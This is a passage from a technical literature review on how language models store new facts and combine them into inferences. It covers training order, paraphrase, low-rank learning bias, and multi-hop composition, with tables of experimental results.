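In the two-stage biography experiment, the model learns every fact before it sees any questions, which is the order Feng and colleagues favor. This order failed when each person had only one biography and the six facts always appeared in the same sequence. The model could recite the biographies, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name.

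Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by training a linear classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 2% or less until just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had associated the employer with all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, and hardly at all with the person's name alone. A question contains only the name, so the model could not recall the employer.

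With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly all six facts right after the name, and the model answered 96.6% of the held-out questions correctly. It answered 41% correctly with rewording alone and 70% with shuffling alone. The training order of facts and questions was the same every time.

For Feng and colleagues' account, this means that the model "already knows" a fact only if it can recall the fact when asked a question, not just recite it. The dax facts probably met this condition easily, because each sentence puts the city right after the person's name and the invented verb, with no other details that the model could associate with the city instead.

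The link that Mehri and Schütze found between readable facts and generalization supports the same conclusion. The correlations remained strong (0.70 to 0.82) after they controlled for the model's recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appear in pretraining text.

Rewording doesn't always help. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B with new scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, then tested it on multiple-choice questions that required an inference from these documents. The model got 41.3% right before training, 42.1% after repeating the original documents and 41.7% after training on paraphrases as well. It got 50.9% right when the same number of tokens went to textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the documents. These texts contained the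 tested phrases less often than the originals did, which suggests that they didn't simply give away the answers.

### How many phrasings does fine-tuning have to cover?

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) derived when the two-stage order should succeed, using a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP. In pretraining, each fact appears in *K* of *R* equivalent phrasings, such as "was born in" and "hails from". The model learns to rely on these phrasings to recall the answer, but a question doesn't contain them.

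Fine-tuning can solve this by making the question format activate the same internal features as the phrasings. The model can then answer questions about facts that fine-tuning never repeated, as long as the fine-tuning questions cover enough of the phrasings. With *n* such questions, under the theorem's conditions, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

*R* exp(−*nK*²/2*R*²).

If there are 50 phrasings and each fact appears in five of them, the bound with 2,000 questions is 50*e*⁻¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If each fact appears in only one phrasing, reaching the same bound takes 50,000 questions. If *nK* is too small compared with *R*, the error rate can stay above a fixed level however well the model has stored the facts. In experiments with GPT-2 on films and their directors, accuracy rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of questions.

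The second example roughly matches the failed biography experiment, which had about 50 phrasings for each kind of fact, one biography per person and questions about 50,000 people. The bound would put the error rate near 0.2%, but the model got about 90% of its answers wrong. The theorem assumes a much wider model, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does point to something the theory leaves out. In the biographies, the model tied a person's employer to their birth date or university. It can't do that in Xu and Chen's data, because the text before the person's name is the same for everyone.

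### Practice with questions can change how a model stores facts

Mixing the biographies and questions gave 86.6% accuracy even with one biography per person. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with biographies of 10,000 people, using pretrained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models of about three to four billion parameters. Mixed training beat two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points, although both methods taught the models the biographies and the training questions.

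They also located where the two-stage Llama model failed. They trained a linear classifier to read answers from the activations that questions produce, then applied it to the activations that the biographies produce. The classifier found many of the right answers in the biographies' activations but far fewer in those of the held-out questions. The model had therefore stored the facts, but the questions didn't produce the right internal query for them, which in Feng and colleagues' terms means the upstream part was missing.

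However, mixed training doesn't work quite as their hypothesis would suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their model learned the answers to the training questions before it learned the biographies of the same people. It learned the biographies of the held-out people later, and then became able to answer questions about them. Raising the share of questions in the mix also improved accuracy on held-out people. A question gives the model only a name, so learning to answer it may tie the fact to the name, and the model may then store biographies in the same way.

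If so, storage and retrieval can come to match in two ways. Feng and colleagues describe later parts of the model adapting to how it stores facts it has already learned. The biography results suggest that training on questions can also change how the model stores facts it learns afterwards. This might be part of the unknown reason OLMo-7b generalized slightly after implications-first training, since that model was also trained on implications before it learned the test facts.

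### Does pre-instruction-tuning contradict the order effect?

Jiang and colleagues tried to use this second possibility. Developers usually train a model on new documents and then instruction-tune it on questions with answers. They moved some of the question training before the test documents and called this pre-instruction-tuning. Accuracy on the test films rose from 30.3% to 45.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 46.4% to 62.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Mixing the test documents back into the question phase of the standard method left the smaller model's accuracy at 30.2%, so the standard method's lower accuracy wasn't caused by the model forgetting those documents during that phase.

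This comparison doesn't conflict with the dax result, because it varies whether the test facts come before or after the practice, and in the dax experiment they always come after.

One of the paper's ablations does test the same order as the dax experiment, however. Jiang and colleagues kept the test documents last and rearranged the training documents and their questions, with each appearing three times:

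| Order for each training film | Accuracy on test films |
|---|---|
| Questions three times, then document three times | 38.2% |
| Document three times, then questions three times | 27.2% |
| Questions then document, in each of three passes | 45.9% |
| Document then questions, in each of three passes | 43.2% |

Putting each document before its questions in all three passes barely matters, because the questions still come before the document's next appearance. But when all three appearances of a document come before its questions, accuracy falls to 27.2%, about the same as training on the test documents with almost no question practice (27.6%). Facts-first order is clearly worse here. The 11-point gap amounts to about 140 of the roughly 1,260 test questions.

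There are two plausible reasons for the difference from the dax result. One is that the model may not have learned the training documents from three appearances, since each document contains many facts. Jiang and colleagues used ten passes for the test documents, and accuracy kept improving as the model came closer to memorizing them. If the model had not yet stored a fact when it reached the question about it, then it did not learn the fact first, even though the document came first.

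The other reason is that the film questions are about the facts themselves. A model that has learned who edited *Oppenheimer* from a question already links the film to the right name when it reaches the document. A wug sentence, which pairs someone with the tiger, doesn't help the model store "Tokyo" until it has linked the tiger to Tokyo. Questions-first training might therefore help a model retrieve facts, while facts-first training helps it learn to turn them into implications. Repeating the film experiment with questions about implications would test this.

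Another result from the same paper is closer to the dax experiment. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the questions in a separate phase before the documents, accuracy on the test films was 32.5%, compared with 45.4% from mixing the training questions with their documents. Accuracy on the training questions fell from almost perfect to 30% after the document phase. This supports the concern that later training on facts may have erased some of what the implications-first dax model learned, although the film documents are much longer than the dax sentences.

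### Earlier implications affect the use of later facts

The alias experiment uses a task close to that of Feng and colleagues, though it doesn't compare facts-first with implications-first order. The model might get a definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra, then a question about what xyz did. To answer "queen", it needs both the new definition and something it learned in pretraining.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Each definition began with one of two random tags. The answers to the questions always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never agreed with those that had the other. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag, even though its training loss showed that it had learned to predict both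 kinds of definition about equally well.

This is good evidence that implications a model has already been trained on can affect how it uses a fact it learns later. But no version of the experiment trained the model on all the questions before the definitions. The two-stage order also isn't essential, since training on all the data together gave an equally strong effect.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage makes the weight change from training on a reliable definition more similar to the change that would help the model answer questions about it. They measured the similarity of the two gradients for new aliases before training on their definitions, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. For a single step of gradient descent, the linearized informative score measures much the same thing.

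They also suggest that the model may store reliable definitions in places it has learned to read from, which is close to the idea of extractive structures. Neither suggestion explains why, when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on new definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

### Can a model tell when it learned something?

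Training order also affects a model's activations. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another, then averaged the model's activations on questions about each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a line in training order. A linear classifier could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not trained on.

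Retraining on an old set moved that set's average to the most recent end of the line. Thirty more passes over all six sets mixed together reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. So, as Feng and colleagues argue, models trained on the same facts can differ internally depending on the order they learned them in.

After extra fine-tuning, a model in the study could identify which of two stages an alias came from about 80% of the time, but there is no evidence that models use this trace when they answer ordinary questions. The test facts are the newest in all three orders, so their age can't explain the dax result.

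No experiment published in 2026 appears to vary the order of facts and their implications directly.

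## Can a simpler learning bias produce the same generalization?

In Feng and colleagues' account, a model infers an implication by retrieving a stored fact and converting it into the answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, find similar generalization in a model with only one layer, which has no later layer to convert the fact. They attribute this result to a general tendency of gradient descent to arrive at some weights rather than others.

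In the task, some invented people appear in the training data with both a city and a language, and others with only a city. For example, the data might include "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris". The test is whether the model predicts that Raul speaks French. The one-layer model has no information about France, and no training sentence mentions both Paris and French, so only Alice connects the two.

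### Two versions of the same model

The model is a single attention layer with no MLP. It takes a name and a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and scores every possible answer. The name and the relation each contribute to the scores through a value matrix, which extracts information from the input, and an output matrix, which turns that information into scores.

Huang and colleagues train two versions. The factorized version keeps the two matrices separate, as real transformers do, while the merged version trains their product as a single matrix. Theorists often merge the matrices to simplify their analysis, since both versions can express the same functions.

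The data covered 80 people and 20 city-language pairs, with four people per pair. Only one of the four appeared with a language. Both versions learned the training sentences perfectly, but only the factorized version could also predict the missing languages.

In the merged version, each combination of a name and an answer has its own weight. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" raises Raul's weight for Paris and lowers his weights for all other answers. French and German are equally wrong as answers to where Raul lives, so this training doesn't make the model favor either one for him. Training on Alice's sentences doesn't help, because it changes only Alice's weights.

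In the factorized version, each name and each answer has a vector, and the score depends on how well the two vectors line up. Alice's vector has to line up with the vectors for both Paris and French, which pulls those two vectors toward each other. When training moves Raul's vector toward Paris, it also moves toward French. The relation then determines whether a city or a language scores highest. Huang and colleagues solved a small case with three pairs and found that the name vectors lay in a plane, and the vectors for the two relations pointed in opposite directions at right angles to it.

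### The norm that training minimizes

Once a model gets every training answer right, it can keep reducing its loss by making its weights larger. The weights therefore never converge, but their direction can. Theorists describe that direction by finding the smallest weights that give each correct training answer a margin of at least 1, meaning it scores at least 1 higher than any wrong answer. The two versions measure "smallest" differently.

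The merged version minimizes the Frobenius norm ‖*W*‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorized version keeps both of its matrices small, and the least total size that can produce a given product *W* is

‖*W*‖₊ = min ½(‖*W*_O‖_F² + ‖*W*_V‖_F²), over all pairs with *W*_O*W*_Vᵀ = *W*.

This quantity is the nuclear norm, often written with a star. It equals the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate patterns *uv*ᵀ that add up to the matrix. A matrix whose rows share a pattern tends to have a smaller nuclear norm than one whose rows have separate patterns.

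Four people who live in Paris are enough to show the difference. Let the entries below stand for how strongly each name favors Paris over other cities and French over other languages:

| | Alice | Raul | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* | *x* | *x* |

Training fixes the five 1s but not *x*. The squared Frobenius norm is 5 + 3*x*², which is smallest at *x* = 0. For *x* between 0 and 1, the squared nuclear norm is

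5 + 3*x*² + 2√3(1 − *x*),

which is smallest where 6*x* = 2√3, or *x* = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

| *x* | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

At *x* = 0, the French row is quite different from the Paris row, and the matrix needs two strong patterns. Raising *x* makes the rows more alike. At *x* = 1, a single pattern would be enough, but it would have to be stronger, so the minimum lies between 0 and 1.

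Huang and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose each pair has *m*_train people with both a city and a language and *m*_test people with only a city. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the margin of the right language for a city-only person is at least

min(√(*m*_train/*m*_test), 1).

With one training person and three test people, the guaranteed margin is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, as in the small example. In the merged version's solution, the right language only ties with the others. Any positive margin puts the right answer first, so one person like Alice is enough for each pair. With 100 city-only people per pair, the guaranteed margin falls to 0.1, but the right answer still always ranks first.

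The proof leaves some gaps. It holds the model's attention to the name and the relation fixed, and it needs a technical assumption to rule out certain asymmetric solutions. Huang and colleagues also only conjecture that gradient descent on the factorized version reaches the solution with the smallest norm when there are more than two possible answers. Their one-layer experiment suggests that gradient descent gets close enough. The theorem also describes the end point of very long training, which is a bigger concern for large models. OLMo-7b learned its FIRST-HOP facts in about two dozen updates, starting from weights that pretraining had already shaped.

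### Arbitrary pairs in large models

The theorem makes no distinction between sensible and arbitrary pairs. If everyone from Brazil in the training data codes in Assembly, the model should predict that the next person from Brazil does too. Huang and colleagues tested this on five large models, using 100 invented names and five pairs of each kind. Each pair had four people with both attributes and 16 with only the first, so the theorem's bound would be √(4/16) = 0.5. These are the mean ranks of the missing attribute:

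| Model | City and language, true | City and language, re-paired | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

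These ranks are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues, who used 20 candidates, all of them possible answers to the question. Here there are ten candidates, the five first attributes and the five second ones, so a random order gives a mean rank of 4.5. A better baseline is 2, because fine-tuning also teaches the model that a programming language comes after "codes in", and a model that learned only this would rank the five programming languages first, in arbitrary order.

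Of the 20 test ranks for arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1. Most of the models therefore learned arbitrary associations from four examples each, but OLMo-7B learned little about professions and colors, and Qwen-2-7B failed on two of the four sets. These ranks are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate with the lowest test rank for each model and set.

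The true city-language pairs are weaker evidence about the theorem. The models had already learned which language people speak in Paris, and the FIRST-HOP results show that they can use such facts without seeing any implications in fine-tuning. In the re-paired set, where Paris is paired with Mandarin, these facts conflict with the training data, which probably explains some of the worse ranks.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 real names from PopQA, a set of factual questions. They assigned each person one of ten birthplaces and a matching sport, and the training data included both facts for half the people. The mean ranks of the correct sport ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for ranking the sports at random. The Llama-3-8B result (2.29) is unreliable because its standard error is 4.26.

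### Is this hallucination?

Huang and colleagues argue that one mechanism produces both the result for true pairs, which they call generalization, and the results for arbitrary pairs, which they call hallucination. This raises a reasonable practical worry that if a company fine-tunes a model on records in which a few people from one office happen to share an unrelated trait, the model may attribute that trait to everyone else in the office.

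But the label depends on what the experimenter regards as a real rule. The link between cities and animals in Feng and colleagues' dax task is as arbitrary as the one between Brazil and Assembly, yet they count naming the right animal as successful reasoning. In both experiments every training example fits the rule, so the model has no evidence that the rule is false. The models' general knowledge does little to stop them from extending an implausible pattern, though it has some effect, since they did better on true language pairs than on re-paired ones.

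### Could the dax result come from shared directions?

The dax task is Huang and colleagues' task with animals in place of languages. With about four training people and one test person per city, the bound would be min(√4, 1) = 1. A model might therefore rank the right animals highly because its weights give Tokyo and the tiger a shared direction, without reading out a stored city and converting it to an animal.

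However, the theorem assumes that the model trains on all the sentences together, so it doesn't apply to experiments that train in stages, such as the dax experiment.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, extend this kind of theory to learning in stages. In one example, a model is trained on "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then tested on whether it classifies the chair as furniture. They prove that a simplified one-layer model succeeds if it learns both uses before the sofa's category, but fails if it learns the sofa's category before the sofa's use. The internal vectors for the chair and the sofa nearly coincide in the first case and stay almost at right angles in the second.

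The experiments follow the same pattern, though less sharply in pretrained models. These are the success rates:

| Model | All together | Sofa's category last | Sofa's use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The pretrained models presumably knew that chairs are furniture, which may be why they still did fairly well in the bad order.

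Of the 2026 experiments, this is the closest to the dax comparison, and it shows that an order effect alone doesn't prove extractive structures. But the fact about the chair, which corresponds to the test person, always comes in the first stage, whereas the facts about the test people come last in the dax experiment.

A rough calculation with the factorized model suggests that this difference matters. Suppose that training on a sentence moves the name's vector and the answer's vector toward each other. In implications-first order, the vectors for four people and the tiger first move toward a common direction. When the model then learns that these people dax Tokyo, Tokyo's vector moves toward that direction too. A new person who daxes Tokyo then moves toward Tokyo, and therefore toward the tiger. Swapping the first two steps gives facts-first order, and the new person ends up in much the same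 place. The chair, however, gets no training after the first stage, so its vector stays put when "resting" later moves toward the sofa.

If this is right, shared directions should produce about the same generalization in both dax orders. They could then explain why OLMo-7b improves slightly even after implications-first training, but not why it does so much better after facts-first training. They might explain more of the result in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, where the two orders sometimes work equally well. The calculation needs checking because it ignores the relation words and the way training makes wrong answers less likely. Training Huang and colleagues' one-layer model on the dax data in all three orders would check it and would take little compute.

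### Direct links in two-step questions

FIRST-HOP is harder to explain with the low-rank account. Its fine-tuning data contains no implications, so *m*_train is 0, and so is the guaranteed margin. The pretraining data does include many real people who live in Tokyo and speak Japanese, and they could serve the same role as Alice, but then training again happens in stages.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, apply the nuclear-norm argument to a version in which no person has both attributes. The model learns the step from head to bridge and the step from bridge to tail, and must combine them. They prove that their one-layer model fails at this unless it also learns to map each bridge entity to itself. The same idea is behind Ma and colleagues' sentence "The name of Alice is Alice".

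Unless the model is trained to answer "Tokyo" when given "Tokyo", the word as an answer and the word as an input are unrelated to it. With that training, the input "Tokyo" has both "Tokyo" and "Japanese" as answers, just as "Alice" has both "Paris" and "French". Xu and colleagues prove a similar result and point out that the two problems are then the same. Lin and colleagues argue that large language models learn to map a word to itself in pretraining because they learn to repeat words.

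The solution in their one-layer model links the head directly to the tail. To look for such links in large models, they fine-tuned the models on single-step facts and then shortened the two-step questions by leaving out the first relation. For example, a prompt might ask in what city a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. When a fine-tuned model answered the full question correctly, fine-tuning had usually also made the right city more probable after the shortened prompt. This is consistent with a direct link, but it would also happen if the model internally inferred the author and then recalled the author's birthplace.

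A direct link from a person to an answer works well if the person has only one city, but if the person was born in one city and works in another, the link must depend on which city the question is about. Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-step relations from one to nine in several small transformers trained from scratch. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one relation in the models with modern designs, and fell steadily as the number of relations grew. In GPT-2, stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, or smaller starting weights recovered much of the accuracy. The activations for a head and its relation then came to resemble those for the bridge itself, which looks more like retrieving the bridge than taking a shortcut.

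An even simpler mechanism may be enough for some other tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices acts much like adding one constant vector to its activations.

### What would separate the two accounts?

| Result | Shared low-rank structure | Extractive structures |
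|---|---|---|
| The one-layer model supplies missing languages | Explains it | No later layer to convert the city |
| Large models learn arbitrary pairs from mixed training | Explains it | Explains it |
| OLMo-7b infers languages in FIRST-HOP | Only with help from pretraining | Explains it |
| Facts-first beats implications-first in OLMo-7b | Probably does not explain it | Explains it |
| OLMo-7b improves slightly after implications-first | Probably explains it | Does not explain it |
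| The weight graft transfers the step from city to animal | Makes no clear prediction | Explains it |
| Early and late layers support different inferences | A one-layer theory can't address it | Explains it |

Extractive structures explain more of the results in large models, but the two accounts may be compatible. A preference for shared structure could explain why a model trained on implications learns a general step from city to animal instead of memorizing each person's animal.

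The dax task has only one relation between people and cities, which is the easiest case for a direct link. A better test would give each person two cities through two invented verbs, with a matching pair of verbs for the animals. If the model reads out the city the question refers to, it should still find the right animal for a new person. If it relies on direct links, it should often give the person's other animal.

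A second test would replace the model's representation of a new person's name with its representation of the word "Nairobi" from an ordinary sentence. In the dax data, cities appear only as answers, so training never linked the input "Nairobi" to an animal. If the wug prompt produces "zebra" after the replacement, later layers must be able to convert the city into the animal without using any link from the person's name. Running the test on the implications-first model too would show whether its small improvement comes from the same kind of conversion.

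## What must a model already have seen for a new fact to combine with old ones?

Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can draw inferences from a stored fact only if it has learned to do so on earlier facts. The low-rank account also requires earlier examples, such as people whose city and language are both given. But neither account specifies how similar those examples must be to the new fact. To say what language John Doe's neighbors speak, a model might need to have seen implications about John Doe, about other people in Tokyo, or just about some people in some cities. Studies from 2026 give answers that at first seem to conflict.

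### People who appear in no two-step sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six ordinary attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. Every biography came in five reworded and reordered versions, which Allen-Zhu and Li had found necessary for reliable retrieval.

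The people were split into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group. For the first group only, the pretraining text also included two-step sentences. Some left out the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). Some were in English and others in a structured notation of entities, relations and values. Karmim and colleagues compared nine mixtures, eight with two-step data and one that only restated single facts in the notation.

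They then fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the first group, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the whole second group. These are the shares of two-step questions that the models answered exactly right in five of the nine conditions:

| Added pretraining data | First group (exposed) | Second group (unexposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| English, bridge named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
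| English, bridge left out | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Notation, bridge left out | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| English and notation, both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Missing knowledge doesn't explain the model's failure on the second group. In the last condition, it answered 82% of single-fact questions about these people correctly. Even when it answered both relevant single-fact questions correctly, it never got the two-step question right. A Llama-style model of the same size showed the same pattern.

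Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see two-step text in pretraining, and that this text teaches it associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

The result for the first group may not show much composition either. Karmim and colleagues kept questions about the test people out of fine-tuning, but the pretraining text included two-step sentences about them. A model could have memorized, as a single fact, that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, without doing any out-of-context reasoning (OCR).

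Two of the paper's own figures point this way. The best model answered 76% of the two-step questions correctly, but it could name the right friend or enemy only 60% of the time, so it must have answered some questions without being able to name the bridge. Its two-step accuracy was also lower, at 60%, on the questions where it knew both single facts. If it had been combining facts, knowing both should have helped. (The single-fact figures don't fully agree with each other, since the paper also gives an overall accuracy of 99% for these people.)

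Memorization would also explain why the sentences were useless when they named the bridge. Once "Delia Crane" appears in the text, the model can predict "Ashford" from facts it has learned about her, without connecting the city to Marcus Halloway.

The data also did little to encourage anything but memorization. On average, each person is the friend of one other person and the enemy of one, so a step like the one from Delia Crane to Ashford helps with only about two people. In the dax experiment, four training people share each city, and the step from city to animal helps with all of them. An experiment in which a few people are each the friend of many others might therefore turn out differently.

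### A practiced second step

People in the second group never appeared as the subject of a two-step sentence, and their friends never appeared as the bridge in one. Karmim and colleagues didn't test people who had never been the subject but whose friends had been the bridge, so we can't tell from their results which kind of exposure matters.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes an experiment with 2,000 invented entities, 200 relations, and 40,000 single facts that each lead from one entity to another. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all of these facts, together with 273,600 two-step examples built from 95% of them. We can call that 95% practiced, because the model has used these facts inside longer chains, and the other 5% unpracticed. The model trains on the unpracticed facts from the start too, so they don't arrive later than the practiced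 ones.

| First step | Second step | Accuracy on unseen two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Over 80% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Almost 0% |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Almost 0% |

A fact that the model has never used in a chain can serve as the first step but not as the second. Practice with 38,000 other facts did not help with the 2,000 unpracticed ones, which supports Karmim and colleagues' view that models don't learn a general procedure. But only the second step has to be familiar, not the person or thing at the start of the question.

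The researchers traced this difference to the two halves of the network. They first read out what each layer's activations would predict if that layer were the last. By layer 5, the bridge entity was prominent at the token for the first relation. The final answer became more probable only in later layers, at the token for the second relation.

They then tested whether the model represents a bridge in the same way whichever fact leads to it. While the model answered a two-step question, they replaced its layer-5 activation for the bridge with one from a different single fact whose answer is the same entity. This is like replacing the "Tokyo" that the model reaches from John Doe with the "Tokyo" that it reaches from another person. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model could still answer when the replacement came from a practiced fact, and this change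 coincided with its improvement on fully practiced questions. Later still, replacements from unpracticed facts worked too, just as the model became able to use unpracticed first steps. Replacing the activation with noise made the model fail, which shows that it depends on this activation.

This is why an unpracticed first step can work: the model eventually produces the bridge in the form that the upper layers need. The second step fails because single facts never train the upper layers to start from an entity and look something up. When the model completes a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it on to the output.

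Two measurements support this. For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer almost perfectly reproduces what the upper layers compute, but it does much worse on two-step questions. The researchers also blocked attention between tokens, a few layers at a time. Stopping the second relation from attending to the first in layers 6 to 8 reduced two-step accuracy to almost zero. Stopping the relation from attending to the entity in those layers barely affected recall of single facts.

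### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

If this diagnosis is right, the unpracticed facts should work as second steps once the upper layers learn them. The researchers tested this by training only layers 6 to 8 on the unpracticed facts, giving those layers internal representations of the entity and relation instead of the words. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed, although it had seen no further two-step examples of these facts.

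They also tried a looped model, in which the bottom four layers and the top four share the same weights. The model in effect runs one block of layers twice, so whatever the block learns about a single fact is available for both steps. These are its accuracies:

| Looped model and data | Only second step unpracticed | Both steps unpracticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented entities | 97% | 84% |
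| Llama-style, invented entities | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, sentences based on Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, sentences based on Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

Sharing weights works only if the first pass outputs the bridge entity in a form that the same layers can use as input. The cosine similarity between the bridge's representation at layer 5 and the same entity's representation at layer 1 was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. Lin and colleagues address the same gap between a word's representation as an answer and as an input by training on sentences that map each bridge to itself.

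Another variant shows that both halves have to match. After each pass through the data, the researchers trained the top four layers on all the single facts, this time using the ordinary word vectors as input. Accuracy with an unpracticed second step rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy with an unpracticed *first* step fell from over 80% to about 6%, apparently because the upper layers had changed which form of the bridge they could use.

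### Which step is new in Feng and colleagues' experiments?

The dax experiment fits this pattern. Only the first step is new for the test people, because the model has practiced going from the same cities to their animals with the training people. Karmim and colleagues' conclusion would still predict failure, because no implication about the test people appears in training.

| Experiment | Head to bridge | Bridge to tail | Result |
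|---|---|---|---|
| Dax, facts-first | New (person to city) | Practiced (city to animal) | Good |
| FIRST-HOP | New (person to city) | Probably practiced in pretraining (city to language) | Mean rank 0.00 |
| SECOND-HOP | Probably practiced in pretraining (landmark to city) | New (city to mayor) | Mean rank 1.80 |
| From scratch, first step unpracticed | Unpracticed | Practiced | Over 80% correct |
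| From scratch, second step unpracticed | Practiced | Unpracticed | Almost 0% correct |
| Friends and enemies, second group | Unpracticed | Unpracticed | 1–2% correct |

The order effect adds a condition. A two-step sentence counts as practice only if the model can already take the first step, which it can't yet do when the implications come first.

The SECOND-HOP results are harder to reconcile. Fine-tuning teaches Feng and colleagues' model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe as a standalone fact, so the model has never used it as the second step of an inference. The transformers trained from scratch get almost every question of this kind wrong. OLMo-7b and the other three pretrained models do worse on SECOND-HOP than on FIRST-HOP, as expected, but none fails completely.

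Part of the discrepancy may come from the scoring. A mean rank of 1.80 over 20 questions means that the correct names fall a total of 36 places short of first. Two very bad answers could account for all 36, with the right name first for the other 18 landmarks. Or the right name could come second four times and third sixteen times, and never first. So even with only 20 candidates, the same mean rank is compatible with the model putting the right name first anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. The experiment with invented entities counts an answer as correct only if it ranks first.

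But the lenient measure can't explain everything. A model with no link between the Senso-ji Temple and John Doe would have an expected rank of 9.5. Some information about the new mayor must be affecting the answer, and pretraining is the most likely reason.

In the artificial data, a fact is always an entity followed by a relation, so the lower layers can always finish the lookup at the relation. In ordinary text, the relation may come before or after the entity, and the answer may come many words after the entity. Pretraining may therefore have taught OLMo-7b's late layers to look up facts about an entity that earlier layers supply. If they learned to do this for cities and mayors in general, training on a single new fact could store it where the model can use it to answer a two-step question. The freezing results fit this explanation, since training only OLMo-7b's last eight layers, which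 resembles the upper-layer remedy above, gave an even better SECOND-HOP rank.

OLMo-7b is also four times as deep as the artificial model, which leaves more room for a second lookup before the last layers. The results in the paper on invented entities don't show whether depth or varied text makes the difference, because its ordinary models differ from OLMo-7b in both. Training the eight-layer model on facts in many different phrasings would help separate the two. Its failures could also be scored by mean rank among 20 candidates, since a rank well below the chance value of 9.5 would mean the failure is less complete than it looks.

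For now, it seems safest to assume that practice with the second step helps a lot but is not strictly required, at least in pretrained models.

### Facts that are easy to read out

The swaps of bridge representations show that the first step has a condition too. It must deliver the bridge in a form that later layers can use. Mehri and Schütze provide the broadest evidence for something like this in pretrained models. They call a fact "active" if it supports further generalization and "inert" if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

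To measure how readable a relation is, they gave the model prompts such as "Paris is located in" and recorded its activations at "Paris". They reduced each activation to 16 numbers, trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them, and tested it on places outside its training set. They did this before any fine-tuning and without using the places they later held out to test the model.

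For fine-tuning, the researchers presented the arbitrary labels as details from a novel, so that the model would not have to learn something false about the real world. One sentence was "the emblem of Italy shows the crab". Nothing in the sentences indicated that the emblem depends on the continent. Across relations, the correlation with success on held-out places was only 0.63 to 0.74 for recall, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for readability.

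Much of the correlation for recall arose because well-recalled relations also tend to be readable. It dropped to between 0.40 and 0.58 with readability held fixed, while the correlation for readability stayed between 0.79 and 0.86 with recall held fixed. The choice of animals as labels hardly mattered. When Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment in one model with 13 other categories of words, the correlation was always between 0.91 and 0.93.

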